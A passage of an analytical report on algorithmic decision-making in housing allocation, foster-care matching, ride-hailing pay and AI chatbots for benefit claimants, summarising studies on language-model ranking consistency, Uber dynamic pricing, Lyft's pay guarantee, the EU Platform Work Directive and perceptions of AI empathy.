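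The queues would at least let staff tell clients their place in line and estimate their wait. Interviewees were divided about sharing this information. One said people would be less willing to engage with the government if they knew they would wait ten years, and others feared that a wrong estimate would break clients' trust. But a client needs some idea of her wait to estimate p and decide whether to refuse a flat, which is her one formal choice. Withholding the estimate to keep her hopeful may preserve a good relationship with staff but make that choice harder.

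### Language models that disagree with themselves

An agency could also ask a language model to rank its clients. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tried this with real questionnaires from homeless households in St. Louis. They showed a model about 40% of the possible pairs of households, asked which household in each pair should get the more intensive housing, and combined the answers into a full ranking. They did this twice with each of two models and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

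ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of households and d is how many places a household moved between the two rankings. A ρ of 1 means an identical order, 0 means no overall relationship and −1 means a complete reversal. If four households come 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th in one run and 2nd, 4th, 1st and 3rd in the next, they move by 1, 2, 2 and 1 places. The squares of these numbers add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

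| Households | Number | Llama 3 (8B), run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek (7B), run 1 against run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

With DeepSeek, a young person's place in one ranking barely predicted her place in the next. Anyone who tests such a system by changing a person's preferences could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the change. The models also seemed to give weight to questions that people had left unanswered, so not answering could affect someone's priority.

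Pokharel and colleagues used small models for this task because they could not send confidential records to outside companies, and today's models are far more capable. The method may also have added noise if each run used different pairs. In a separate task, the researchers asked eight models, most of them larger, about ten published pairs of households ten times each. A model usually gave the same answer when given the same pair again. But it might choose the more vulnerable household in one pair and the household with better prospects in another, much as members of the public had in an earlier experiment.

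The small models' rankings also correlated only weakly with the two official scores (between −0.20 and 0.22). The official scores are poor measures themselves, so this doesn't prove the models wrong. Pokharel and colleagues therefore checked which rankings best predicted whom caseworkers had placed in intensive housing. Among single adults, the main official score ranked someone who got such a place above someone who did not 69% of the time, and Llama did so about 62% of the time. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 57%. Placements probably depended a great deal on whether a suitable home was free at the time.

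In Pokharel (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, a summary of doctoral research, the next step is to test whether a committee of models would be more consistent. It probably would. If two runs correlate at r, a standard formula gives the approximate correlation between the averages of two sets of k runs:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 0.71. But averaging only removes random disagreement. If a model is wrong about who the community wants to put first, averaging ten runs will reproduce that mistake more consistently.

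Caseworkers depart from simple rules too. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), by Pokharel, Das and Fowler, fitted a short set of rules to St. Louis caseworkers' choices between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which lasts longer and offers more support. It treated the decisions that the rules got wrong as discretion. Caseworkers typically used discretion with less vulnerable households, placing some in transitional housing when the rules predicted shelter and doing the opposite for others. Pokharel reports that these departures benefited clients significantly more than random ones would have.

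That is better than the result of Swedish caseworkers' overrides, though doing better than random departures is easy. The method also cannot show why a caseworker departed from the rules. If a mother refused a place because it was far from her children's school, her case would look the same as one in which the caseworker followed a hunch or the building was full.

### Two rankings for each foster child

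The United States had 368,530 children in foster care in 2022. A caseworker usually picks each child's temporary home, and many children have to move again. Foster children had an average of 2.56 placements each in 2015. In *AI can help fix what's broken in foster care*, Flatley and Barkley (2025) welcome a presidential order that calls for AI to "improve caregiver and child matching".

Highsmith (2024), in *Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care*, proposes a way to match foster children to homes without letting either the caseworker or the software decide alone. For each child, the caseworker ranks the available homes by preference, and an algorithm ranks them by how likely it predicts the child is to stay in each one until she returns to her family, the foster family adopts her or she grows too old for foster care. Highsmith uses this prediction as the measure of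 the child's welfare.

A home is a "unanimous improvement" on another if it is higher in both rankings. A home is "unanimous" for a child if no other home is a unanimous improvement on it. A matching is unanimous if giving one more child a home that is unanimous for them, or placing an unplaced child, would always take a unanimous home or a placement away from another child.

Here is an invented case with three children and three homes, called Oak, Elm and Ash:

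| Child | Caseworker's ranking | Predicted stability | Unanimous homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Oak, Elm, Ash | Elm, Oak, Ash | Oak, Elm |
| Ben | Ash, Oak, Elm | Oak, Ash, Elm | Ash, Oak |
| Cleo | Ash, Elm, Oak | Ash, Elm, Oak | Ash |

Ash is not unanimous for Ava, for example, because both rankings put Oak above it.

In most American counties, the first caseworker to find a suitable home gets it. If Ava's caseworker goes first and Ben's goes second, they take Oak and Ash. Cleo gets Elm, although her caseworker and the algorithm both think Ash would be better. Under Highsmith's rule, Cleo must get Ash, because it is her only unanimous home. Ben then needs Oak, which leaves Elm for Ava. This is the only matching that gives all three children unanimous homes. Ava's and Ben's caseworkers both lose their first choice so that Cleo can have the home that her caseworker and the algorithm both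 rank first.

### When preference and prediction conflict

The rule does little to narrow the choice of matchings when the rankings disagree completely. In one of Highsmith's examples, the algorithm ranks the three homes in exactly the reverse of each caseworker's order. No home is then a unanimous improvement on any other, so all six matchings pass the test. Highsmith adds a procedure that starts from a unanimous matching and lets caseworkers trade homes, as long as no child gives up a unanimous home for one that isn't. Since the three caseworkers in the example want different homes, each ends up with her first choice, and the algorithm's predictions don't affect the result.

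Highsmith expects complete conflict to be rare because caseworkers and the algorithm usually both aim at the child's welfare. In ordinary cases, a caseworker's favourite home is unanimous whenever the algorithm considers it acceptable, because nothing ranks above it on her list. For the same reason, the algorithm's favourite is unanimous unless the caseworker declares it unacceptable.

That exception gives caseworkers a reason to lie. Ava's caseworker could claim that only Oak is acceptable. In a version of the rule where children take turns narrowing down the possible matchings, Ava would then get Oak if she went first, but no home if she went last, because Ben would already have Oak. Highsmith proves that no unanimous rule is "strategy-proof", meaning that every such rule sometimes rewards lying.

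A rule meets a weaker standard, "non-obvious manipulability", if a person who doesn't know what others will report can't improve either her best or her worst possible outcome by lying. If Ava's caseworker tells the truth, the best possible outcome is Oak and the worst is Ash. Listing only Oak wouldn't improve the best outcome, and it would make the worst one no placement. Highsmith proves that the turn-taking rule meets this standard when there are no more homes than children, as is nearly always true in foster care. If there were spare homes, a caseworker could cross off the ones she liked least with little risk of leaving the child without a placement.

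The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a two-year study of a child welfare agency where the law required caseworkers to use algorithms, including one whose scores affected foster parents' pay. Good homes were scarce, and caseworkers often altered children's scores to get the foster parents more money.

Nobody yet knows how real caseworkers would respond to Highsmith's rule, because the planned experiment with them had not taken place by the August 2025 draft. In simulations, the rule raised the share of stable placements by 7.8 percentage points according to the draft's introduction, and by 11.2 according to its conclusion. Both figures assume that caseworkers match children and foster parents by race, so they show how the rule might improve on a crude form of judgement. Highsmith trained the algorithm on three-quarters of about 2.3 million past placements. About half of the placements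 in the remaining quarter lasted, and the algorithm predicted correctly 77% of the time whether one would, though a lasting placement isn't always a happy one. The algorithm was also trained only on homes that officials had chosen, so its predictions may be worse for pairings they would never have tried.

Caseworkers may also distrust the software. Highsmith cites a survey in which only 32% of caseworkers agreed that an earlier recommendation system in Pennsylvania did a good job of suggesting the most suitable families.

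### Getting a child's wish into the ranking

In Highsmith's formal model, the children's "preferences" are rankings of homes made by their caseworkers, who stay in the job for an average of only 1.8 years. Foster families can only accept or refuse a child. The mathematics would work equally well if a sixteen-year-old ranked the homes herself, and the rule would then give her wishes the weight it now gives her caseworker's.

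Suppose Cleo tells her caseworker that her brother lives next door to Elm. If the caseworker moves Elm to the top of Cleo's list, both Elm and Ash become unanimous for her. Two matchings now give every child a unanimous home, the earlier one and another with Ava at Oak, Ben at Ash and Cleo at Elm. All three caseworkers prefer the new matching, so the trading procedure selects it and all three children move, even though the algorithm rates each child's new home second. The rule doesn't guarantee that Cleo will live near her brother, since another child might have had a stronger combination of rankings for Elm, but it does specify how her caseworker's preference affects the result.

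The caseworker might instead listen for an hour, write a careful note about the brother and leave the ranking as it was. Cleo could feel just as well understood, but she would still go to Ash.

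## Ride-hailing drivers and the algorithm that assigns their trips

Taxi dispatchers also match people, but they do it all day, and a bad match lasts only as long as the ride. A passenger phones the office, and the dispatcher radios a driver, usually one who is nearby or has waited longest. Dispatchers have discretion. If a driver called Nadia has to collect her son from school across town at half past three, she can ask for a fare going that way, and the dispatcher may save her one or give it to a friend instead. The dispatcher usually can't change what the ride pays, because local rules set the metered fare.

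Companies such as Uber and Lyft use software instead of a human manager or dispatcher to assign, price, rate and discipline work, a practice called algorithmic management. In *“Making Out” While Driving*, the management scholar Lindsey Cameron describes how the software matches a driver with a customer within seconds, gives directions block by block, adjusts fares to demand, and evaluates drivers by their customer ratings and by how many trips they accept and cancel. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that she drove part-time for three years and never spoke to anyone who worked for Uber.

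Taxi drivers could also learn from each other which trips others were getting. Cameron cites a researcher who drove a cab and waited at New York's JFK airport, where queues lasted up to four hours and drivers talked about work. A driver who hears about others' trips can work out whether the dispatcher has favourites. Some ride-hailing drivers use online forums, but most don't, so each sees little beyond her own trip offers.

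### What each control can change

The app gives Nadia more buttons to press than the radio did.

| Control | What she can change | What she cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Going online or offline | When and how long she works | How many other drivers are online |
| Accepting or declining a trip | Whether she does this trip at this price | The price, or what comes next |
| Destination filter | The direction of the trips she gets | Whether anyone wants to go that way |
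| Moving to a busier area | Her chance of an offer | The fares there, or how many drivers follow |
| Working towards a bonus | Whether she reaches the target | The target and the reward |
| Giving good service | What passengers think of her | The rating below which she loses her account |

A driver's strongest control is the switch that takes her offline. If she has to be at the school by half past three, she can stop at three without asking anybody. She may also get paid for the journey if she uses a destination filter, which limits offers to trips heading roughly her way. Platforms restrict how often drivers can use it.

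An offer stays on the screen for only a few seconds. Suppose it pays £9 for 20 minutes' work, or £27 an hour. If Nadia declines and waits ten minutes for a £12 trip of the same length, she earns £12 in 30 minutes, or £24 an hour, and should have accepted the first offer. If she waits only two minutes, she earns nearly £33 an hour and was right to decline. The homeless client deciding whether to refuse a flat has the same problem, but Nadia faces it many times a day and has to guess how long she will wait.

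She also has to guess whether declining a trip will count against her. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with 15 British Uber drivers, some of whom suspected that the software sent fewer trips to drivers who turned them down. One said that after he declined two trips and got no more, he wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" He decided he had better accept the next one even if it didn't suit him. Nobody at the workshop could check whether he was right, but the suspicion led drivers to accept trips they did not want.

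Bonuses can also differ from driver to driver. Uber overhauled its app in 2018, when drivers were increasingly unhappy about their lack of autonomy, transparency and flexibility. *Gamification and work games* (Vasudevan and Chan, 2022) describes how the new version tied individual rewards to what the company needed from its drivers.

### Pay that depends on who you are

When Uber began operating in Britain, a fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. The passenger's price and the driver's fee now vary independently. A driver sees her fee before accepting a trip but not the passenger's price, and Uber forbids her to ask the passenger. Since around the end of 2024 she has been able to see Uber's average cut for the week,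 but not its cut on each trip.

Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" or on patterns in their behaviour. This could work against Nadia, even though it sounds like what she wanted from the dispatcher. Suppose most drivers would refuse a certain trip for less than £14, while Nadia would do it for £10 because it ends near the school. A friendly dispatcher would give her the trip at the standard fare, but a pricing system that had learned her habits could offer her £10.

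A preference-change test would show that the driver's preference influenced the outcome in both cases. If she no longer wanted to go that way, the dispatcher would give the trip to someone else and the software would have to offer her more. But only the dispatcher would be acting on her behalf. Binns and colleagues did not test whether Uber sets pay this way. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal objects more generally to individually set pay, arguing that it undermines people's chance of earning a stable living.

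### Small choices and consent

In a 2024 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Cameron asks why so many people like a job in which software makes most of the decisions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How workers create meaning in the gig economy*, she interviewed 63 drivers over five years for her research on how they find meaning in the work, and she also worked as a driver herself.

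In the Mack Institute's *Is algorithmic management too controlling*, an interview about the 2024 article, Cameron says a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but have more than a hundred interactions with the software. Many of these interactions require a decision, such as whether to accept a trip, follow a suggestion to move or stay online a little longer. She says each decision is "a small choice, but it is very real". These choices differ from the placebo slider that only shuffled a Twitter feed, because a driver who declines a trip doesn't have to do it.

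Drivers use these choices in two ways. Some follow the software's rules and suggestions closely, hoping to benefit, which Cameron calls engagement. Others try to trick the software, which she calls deviance. They switch the app off and on, or turn down several trips in a row to make the area look short of drivers and push up the price.

Cameron argues that both the drivers who obey the algorithm and those who try to outwit it end up consenting, by which she means complying with enthusiasm. Each driver has a method, sees it work some of the time and comes to think of herself as skilled. Drivers in both groups also stay online, which is one of the company's main objectives, because even those outwitting the pricing system are available to passengers while they do it.

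This argument builds on research in factories. In the 1970s, the sociologist Michael Burawoy found that machine operators treated their production quotas as a game they called "making out", and worked hard to win it. In her earlier paper, Cameron found two such games among ride-hailing drivers. In the relational game, drivers gave passengers small gifts and extra services and tracked their success through ratings. In the efficiency game, they avoided doing anything extra and tried to earn as much as possible for their time. The app didn't accurately track what they earned for their time, so they built their own tools. Drivers who played for ratings tended to be on friendly terms with the platform, while those who played for money saw it as an opponent.

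Cameron calls the result a "good bad job", one that people enjoy even though its structure harms them. She says that most app-based workers she talks to like the work or at least prefer it to their alternatives. But many workers don't feel in control. In *Selling the self*, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) contrast the platforms' story of self-made entrepreneurs with what workers often experience. The drivers who met Binns and colleagues sounded as if they had no alternative. One said they had agreed to dynamic pricing, as to many other things, "because we do not have any other option."

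*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* also points out that Cameron implicitly assumes all drivers can use the deviance tactics equally. That seems doubtful, because turning down five trips in a row is much harder for a driver whose rent is due. The interview's larger gap is its lack of earnings data. Cameron explains how drivers come to feel skilled, but not whether their methods made them any money.

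### What happened to pay at Uber

Binns and colleagues studied the records of 258 Uber drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. British data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, the drivers used this right to get their records and gave them to the researchers, who compared the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing with the year after.

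The change in hourly pay depends on what counts as an hour of work. Uber counts only the time a driver spends on the way to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time (tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
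| Excluding waiting time (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Both rows are before costs such as fuel and insurance. The difference between them shows where most of the money went, because

pay per hour logged in = pay per hour on a job × share of time on a job

Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of their time that drivers spent on jobs, which was about 60% before the change and 53% after it. If the share had stayed at 60%, drivers would have earned about £21.50 an hour in the second year. So roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly earnings came from longer waits rather than from lower pay while driving. This is approximate because it treats averages across many drivers as if they belonged to one person.

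Nadia's controls are weakest here. She can choose among the trips she's offered, but she can't reduce the number of other drivers waiting for trips. Uber has little reason to reduce it either, because it doesn't pay drivers while they wait, and passengers get a car faster when many drivers are idle.

Uber's average share of the fare per trip was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive trips, so the per-trip average understates its share of total fares. For example, if one trip costs the passenger £10, all of which goes to the driver, and another costs £40, of which Uber keeps half, Uber's average share is 25%, but it keeps £20 of the £50. Under the old fixed 25% rule, it would have kept £12.50.

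In the drivers' records, the amount Uber kept per hour they spent on trips rose 38%, from £8.47 in the two years to February 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Uber pays its costs other than drivers' pay out of that money, so it isn't all profit.

To check that newcomers weren't distorting the averages, Binns and colleagues looked separately at the 114 drivers who had worked throughout both years. Their hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Of these drivers, 93 were worse off and 21 were better off.

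### Could drivers learn the new system?

A driver's choices about where and when to work are worth more if she can predict what they will bring. Binns and colleagues tested this by training a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and asking it to predict pay in a later year. They scored it with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

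A score of 1 means the prediction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it is worse. Data from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well, with a score of 0.84. Data from 2022 predicted 2023 pay very poorly, with a score of −54, but data from 2023 predicted 2024 pay well, with a score of 0.89.

The researchers concluded that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge useless for a time, though they might gradually rebuild it. But the scores are erratic. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, which is hard to explain if the new system made all the old patterns obsolete. Some of the collapse in scores may come from the model rather than from Uber's new system.

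If drivers did have to start again, they may have experienced it like one of the games Cameron describes. Workers lose interest in a game when the result is too predictable or too uncertain, so a moderately unpredictable pay system could hold drivers' attention better than a fixed rate, even while paying most of them less.

### Uber's reply and other doubts

Uber rejected the study. A spokesperson said, "We do not recognise the figures in this report," and added that UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, according to TaxiPoint. With about 100,000 drivers in the country, that is roughly £10,000 each for the quarter. This total doesn't contradict the study, because it doesn't show how many hours drivers worked. Uber had earlier said that its cut, averaged over the week, had been stable for years. The unchanged average of 25% per trip supports this, although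 Uber's share of total fares can rise while the average per trip stays the same.

The study's 258 drivers volunteered through a campaigning organisation, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. It also can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes at the time, such as an influx of new drivers. Lower demand or more competition would have lengthened waits under the old pricing too. The evidence about how Uber splits each fare is stronger than the evidence about hourly pay, because the new system directly varies the split from trip to trip.

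Findings from the United States are similar. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), by a group that campaigns for low-paid workers, cites Columbia Business School research in which Uber's share rose from about 32% to 42% by the end of 2024.

### A pay guarantee at Lyft

In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. It introduced both changes in large cities three months before it did so in the rest of the country. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used the delay to study 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring areas.

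The study compared drivers under the new policy with similar drivers not yet under it, or with the same drivers a year earlier. Depending on the comparison, weekly hours rose by 8.6% to 33.3%, and hourly earnings by 18.1% to 80.6%.

The larger figures call for caution. Drivers joined the policy by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so everyone who joined in a given week was working that week. The lowest estimates avoid some of this problem because they come from comparing 1,335 drivers who had worked only in Los Angeles with themselves a year earlier. The data also seem to count a week without driving as zero dollars an hour, so working more weeks would look like a pay rise. Li and colleagues could observe only the time between accepting a trip and dropping off the passenger, so the earnings figures would not reflect any increase in waits between trips like the one in Britain.

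The share of drivers' trips that began in busy areas rose by 17%, and the share in rush hour rose by 7%. Drivers also cancelled slightly more often. Those who had already been getting more than 70% of the fare every week had little to gain from the guarantee, but they drove 30.7% more hours, compared with 41.7% more for the others. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the information itself mattered. The guarantee may still have reassured drivers who didn't need it, but seeing how Lyft divided each fare gave drivers a better basis for deciding which trips were worth their time.

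Colorado has passed a similar law, which requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Drivers still cannot set the price, but they can make a better-informed decision about whether to accept the trip.

### Whether the drivers who felt in control did better

None of these studies measured both feelings of control and earnings in the same drivers. Cameron studied how drivers experienced their choices. Binns et al. and Li et al. had detailed earnings records but didn't systematically ask drivers how much control they felt. Together, the studies show that drivers can feel skilled in an industry where pay is falling, but they don't show that the drivers who felt most skilled were the ones who lost money.

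In the British records, drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose after dynamic pricing began had accepted a somewhat larger share of their offers than drivers whose pay fell. This is only indirect evidence, but if turning down trips makes drivers feel in control, those who felt most in control may have done worse. However, the difference was small, and good offers could have caused the higher acceptance rates, since they give drivers less reason to decline. Drivers who follow every suggestion can also feel skilled, according to Cameron, and they would have high acceptance rates.

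A better study would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask drivers each week how much control they had over their work, before the drivers saw their weekly earnings summary, and link the answers to the trip records that drivers can already request. Drivers' sense of control would match their actual control if they reported more of it where their choices had more effect on their trips and pay. To measure that effect, the researchers would also need to compare outcomes for similar drivers in the same place who made different choices. Earnings alone would not be enough, because a driver can earn more just by working in a city with more passengers.

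### The value of flexible hours

Drivers' preference about when to work is the one that clearly changes their work. Working hours would score very high on a preference-change test. If Nadia's son moved to a school that finished at four, she could work half an hour longer from the next day.

Economists measure what this is worth using the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which a person would work a given hour. If w is the hourly pay on offer and r the reservation wage, a driver's total gain is

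S = Σ(w − r)

added up over the hours she works. Suppose Nadia would work a morning hour for £8, but would need £40 for the hour when she collects her son, because she would have to pay somebody else to do it. At £18 an hour, she works the morning hour and gains £10. A fixed shift that included both hours would leave her £12 worse off than not working, although she would take home twice as much money.

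Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, estimated how the lowest pay Uber drivers would accept varied from hour to hour. They found that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's flexible arrangement as they would have from less flexible ones. Hourly pay alone doesn't capture this gain. A driver who says she feels in control may be thinking of her working hours, which she does choose.

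But control over their hours doesn't give drivers control over their pay, and they can value the flexibility while still wanting a say in what they're paid. Flexibility is also worth less to a driver who must work at particular times to earn enough, or who can't predict when those times will be. Some drivers in the British workshop wanted Uber to advise them when to work, so they would spend less time waiting. Binns and colleagues also cite survey research in which platform workers in the UK strongly supported more labour rights, representation and voice.

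Accepting a trip can even weaken a driver's position when she complains. One driver told the researchers that he had challenged Uber about how little of a fare he received. He recalled the company answering, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it."

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

In 2024, the European Union adopted a directive that gives the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms some rights over how software manages them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions and have a human review the significant ones. The directive also makes it easier for people who are self-employed only on paper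 to claim employee status, and it bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Human review, like the appeals in Arkansas, can correct a decision about one person, such as a driver who lost her account because of a false complaint, but it does not change the rule. It would not shorten drivers' waits between trips. To shorten them, drivers would need influence over how many people the platform signs up or whether it pays drivers for waiting, which is more a matter for collective bargaining or pay law than for appeals.

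Information about the systems could be more useful, depending on how much detail platforms give. If Nadia learned whether declining trips affected later offers, she could either decline them without worrying or at least know the consequences of declining.

Only four EU countries met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

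Germany was further behind. Only weeks before the deadline, its upper house was still asking the government for a draft bill, as Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe in *Employees without Employers*. The directive won't benefit the drivers in the British study, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

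## AI that talks to benefit claimants and job seekers

Uber's software sends drivers offers and prices but seldom has a conversation with them. Governments are now testing conversational AI, starting with job seekers. Psychologists have already found that AI can make people feel heard, but their experiments involved no decisions about the participants.

### The author and the label

In an early experiment, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who people thought had written it. Participants recorded a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Either another participant or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot of the time, wrote a reply meant to make them feel understood. The researchers then told each recipient that the reply came from a person or from the chatbot, which was true for some recipients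 and false for others. Recipients rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page that reruns the analysis on the team's public data from 455 people, gives these averages on a seven-point scale:

| Feeling heard | AI | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who really wrote the reply | 5.74 | 5.17 | +0.57 |
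| Who the label named | 5.13 | 5.81 | −0.68 |

These are moderate effects, of roughly 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. They were also independent of each other, since the label cost a reply about the same number of points whoever had written it. An AI reply with an honest label should therefore score

0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11

points relative to a human reply with an honest label, which is close to no difference. An agency could get the full benefit of AI replies only by hiding where they came from.

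The penalty for labelling a message as AI-written seems robust. Harvard Business School AI Institute describes nine later studies, with more than 6,000 participants, in which people rated identical messages worse when they believed AI had written them. But AI's replies can still be rated higher than people's despite this penalty. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) asked 556 people to judge replies to other people's experiences. They rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and AI still rated higher than human writers in studies that revealed who wrote each reply. However, the raters were onlookers, and none of the replies addressed their own problems.

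Outside raters in the study by Yin and colleagues found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions, which may do less to make someone feel heard. This is awkward for an employment service, because a man who has just lost his job may feel better understood by a reply that acknowledges the shock than by one that could get him a job, such as news that a nearby warehouse is hiring.

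### Choosing a person, then rating the AI higher

Most of this research assigned people a human or an AI reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let them choose, and labelled every reply honestly. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and picked a human or an AI reply each time. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and later received replies written for them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, wrote the AI replies in at least three of the studies.

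| Study | People | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead on feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and other writers selected for empathy | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Members of an online research panel | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column is in points on a seven-point scale. In the first study it also includes ratings of how empathetic the reply was.

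The preference for people was consistent but not strong, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. The AI had a large lead over ordinary student writers but a much smaller one over writers selected for their skill, so its lead partly reflects how little practice most people have at writing sympathetic messages to strangers. A good caseworker might do as well as the AI or better.

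The ratings are limited because participants rated only the replies they had chosen. If they chose a human when a situation was especially painful, the human replies dealt with harder situations. The final comparison in the fourth study also excluded anyone who had chosen the same source all six times, which left 119 people.

Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had. In the fourth study, which measured perceived effort on a five-point scale, each extra point was associated with feeling about 0.9 points more heard. When an official takes trouble over a letter, it is reasonable to think they may also take trouble over the case. But a language model can write a long, attentive reply in seconds, so claimants can't judge from its length how thoroughly anyone has searched for a job.

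Nobody was allocating anything in these experiments, so nothing the participants said could change what they received. The same was true of participants in the experiments on the voice effect. These experiments show that AI can make people feel cared for, but not whether that feeling corresponds to actual influence over what they receive.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. People at a jobcentre might have another reason to wait, since a human official may be able to bend a rule.

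### How claimants feel about AI decisions

People can enjoy talking to a chatbot without wanting software to decide their benefit claims. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many extra mistakes they would accept in return for a faster decision.

The first of their three studies surveyed 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming benefits. Participants considered an application that would take a public servant eight weeks. An AI program would be between one and six weeks faster but would wrongly reject between 5% and 30% more applicants. For each of the 36 combinations, they gave a score from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The pattern of scores can be written as

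W = a + bS − cE

where W is willingness to use the AI, S is the number of weeks saved and E is the number of percentage points added to false rejections. The ratio b/c is then the number of extra points of false rejections that people would accept to save a week.

To save one week of waiting, people accepted 2.4 points of extra false rejections in the American study and 5 points in a second study, which asked 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The normal wait in the British scenario was four weeks, so saving one week cut it by 25%, compared with 12.5% in the American scenario. Per 1% of waiting time saved, people in both countries accepted about 0.2 points of extra false rejections. The third study, of 800 Americans, measured speed in percentages and also found 0.2.

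For every 1,000 people with valid claims, the British trade-off would mean 50 more losing money they were owed so that everyone could hear back a week sooner.

On average, people in Britain slightly preferred a public servant to an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate (a score of 45.4), so the exchange rate does not mean that they wanted the AI.

Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the first American study and 5.7 in Britain. This modest gap matters when a government consults the general public. If claimants are a fifth of the population and score 5.9 points lower, the overall average is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A policy based on the overall average would therefore reflect the views of claimants, who depend on the money, less closely than those of everyone else.

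Non-claimants who were asked to imagine themselves as claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI, by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 in the British one, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses. Claimants in Britain predicted non-claimants' answers almost perfectly, while those in the American study were 4.8 points out, so the difference in accuracy between the groups is clearer in Britain. Having claimed another benefit in the past, knowing a claimant or expecting to become one made no detectable difference to non-claimants' accuracy. A sympathetic official who designs a service around what she would want in a claimant's place may therefore be wrong about what claimants want, and so may a model trained mostly on what non-claimants write about poverty.

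In the third study, participants chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants did, although people short of money might be expected to care most about a quick answer. The two groups gave accuracy nearly the same weight. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the study did not identify those priorities.

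In the British study, telling people that a claimant could appeal to a public servant had no detectable effect on their willingness to use AI, although they believed an appeal was possible. The scenarios never offered an AI that made fewer mistakes than the official, which is a real possibility given the Swedish evidence. The first two surveys date from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so attitudes may have changed.

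### Which official is the alternative?

These surveys asked about "a public servant" without describing the person, but people's preference for a human may depend on which human they would get. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of two options and use people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Participants chose whether an AI system or an official should check applications for social welfare, and the official's race, gender and training varied.

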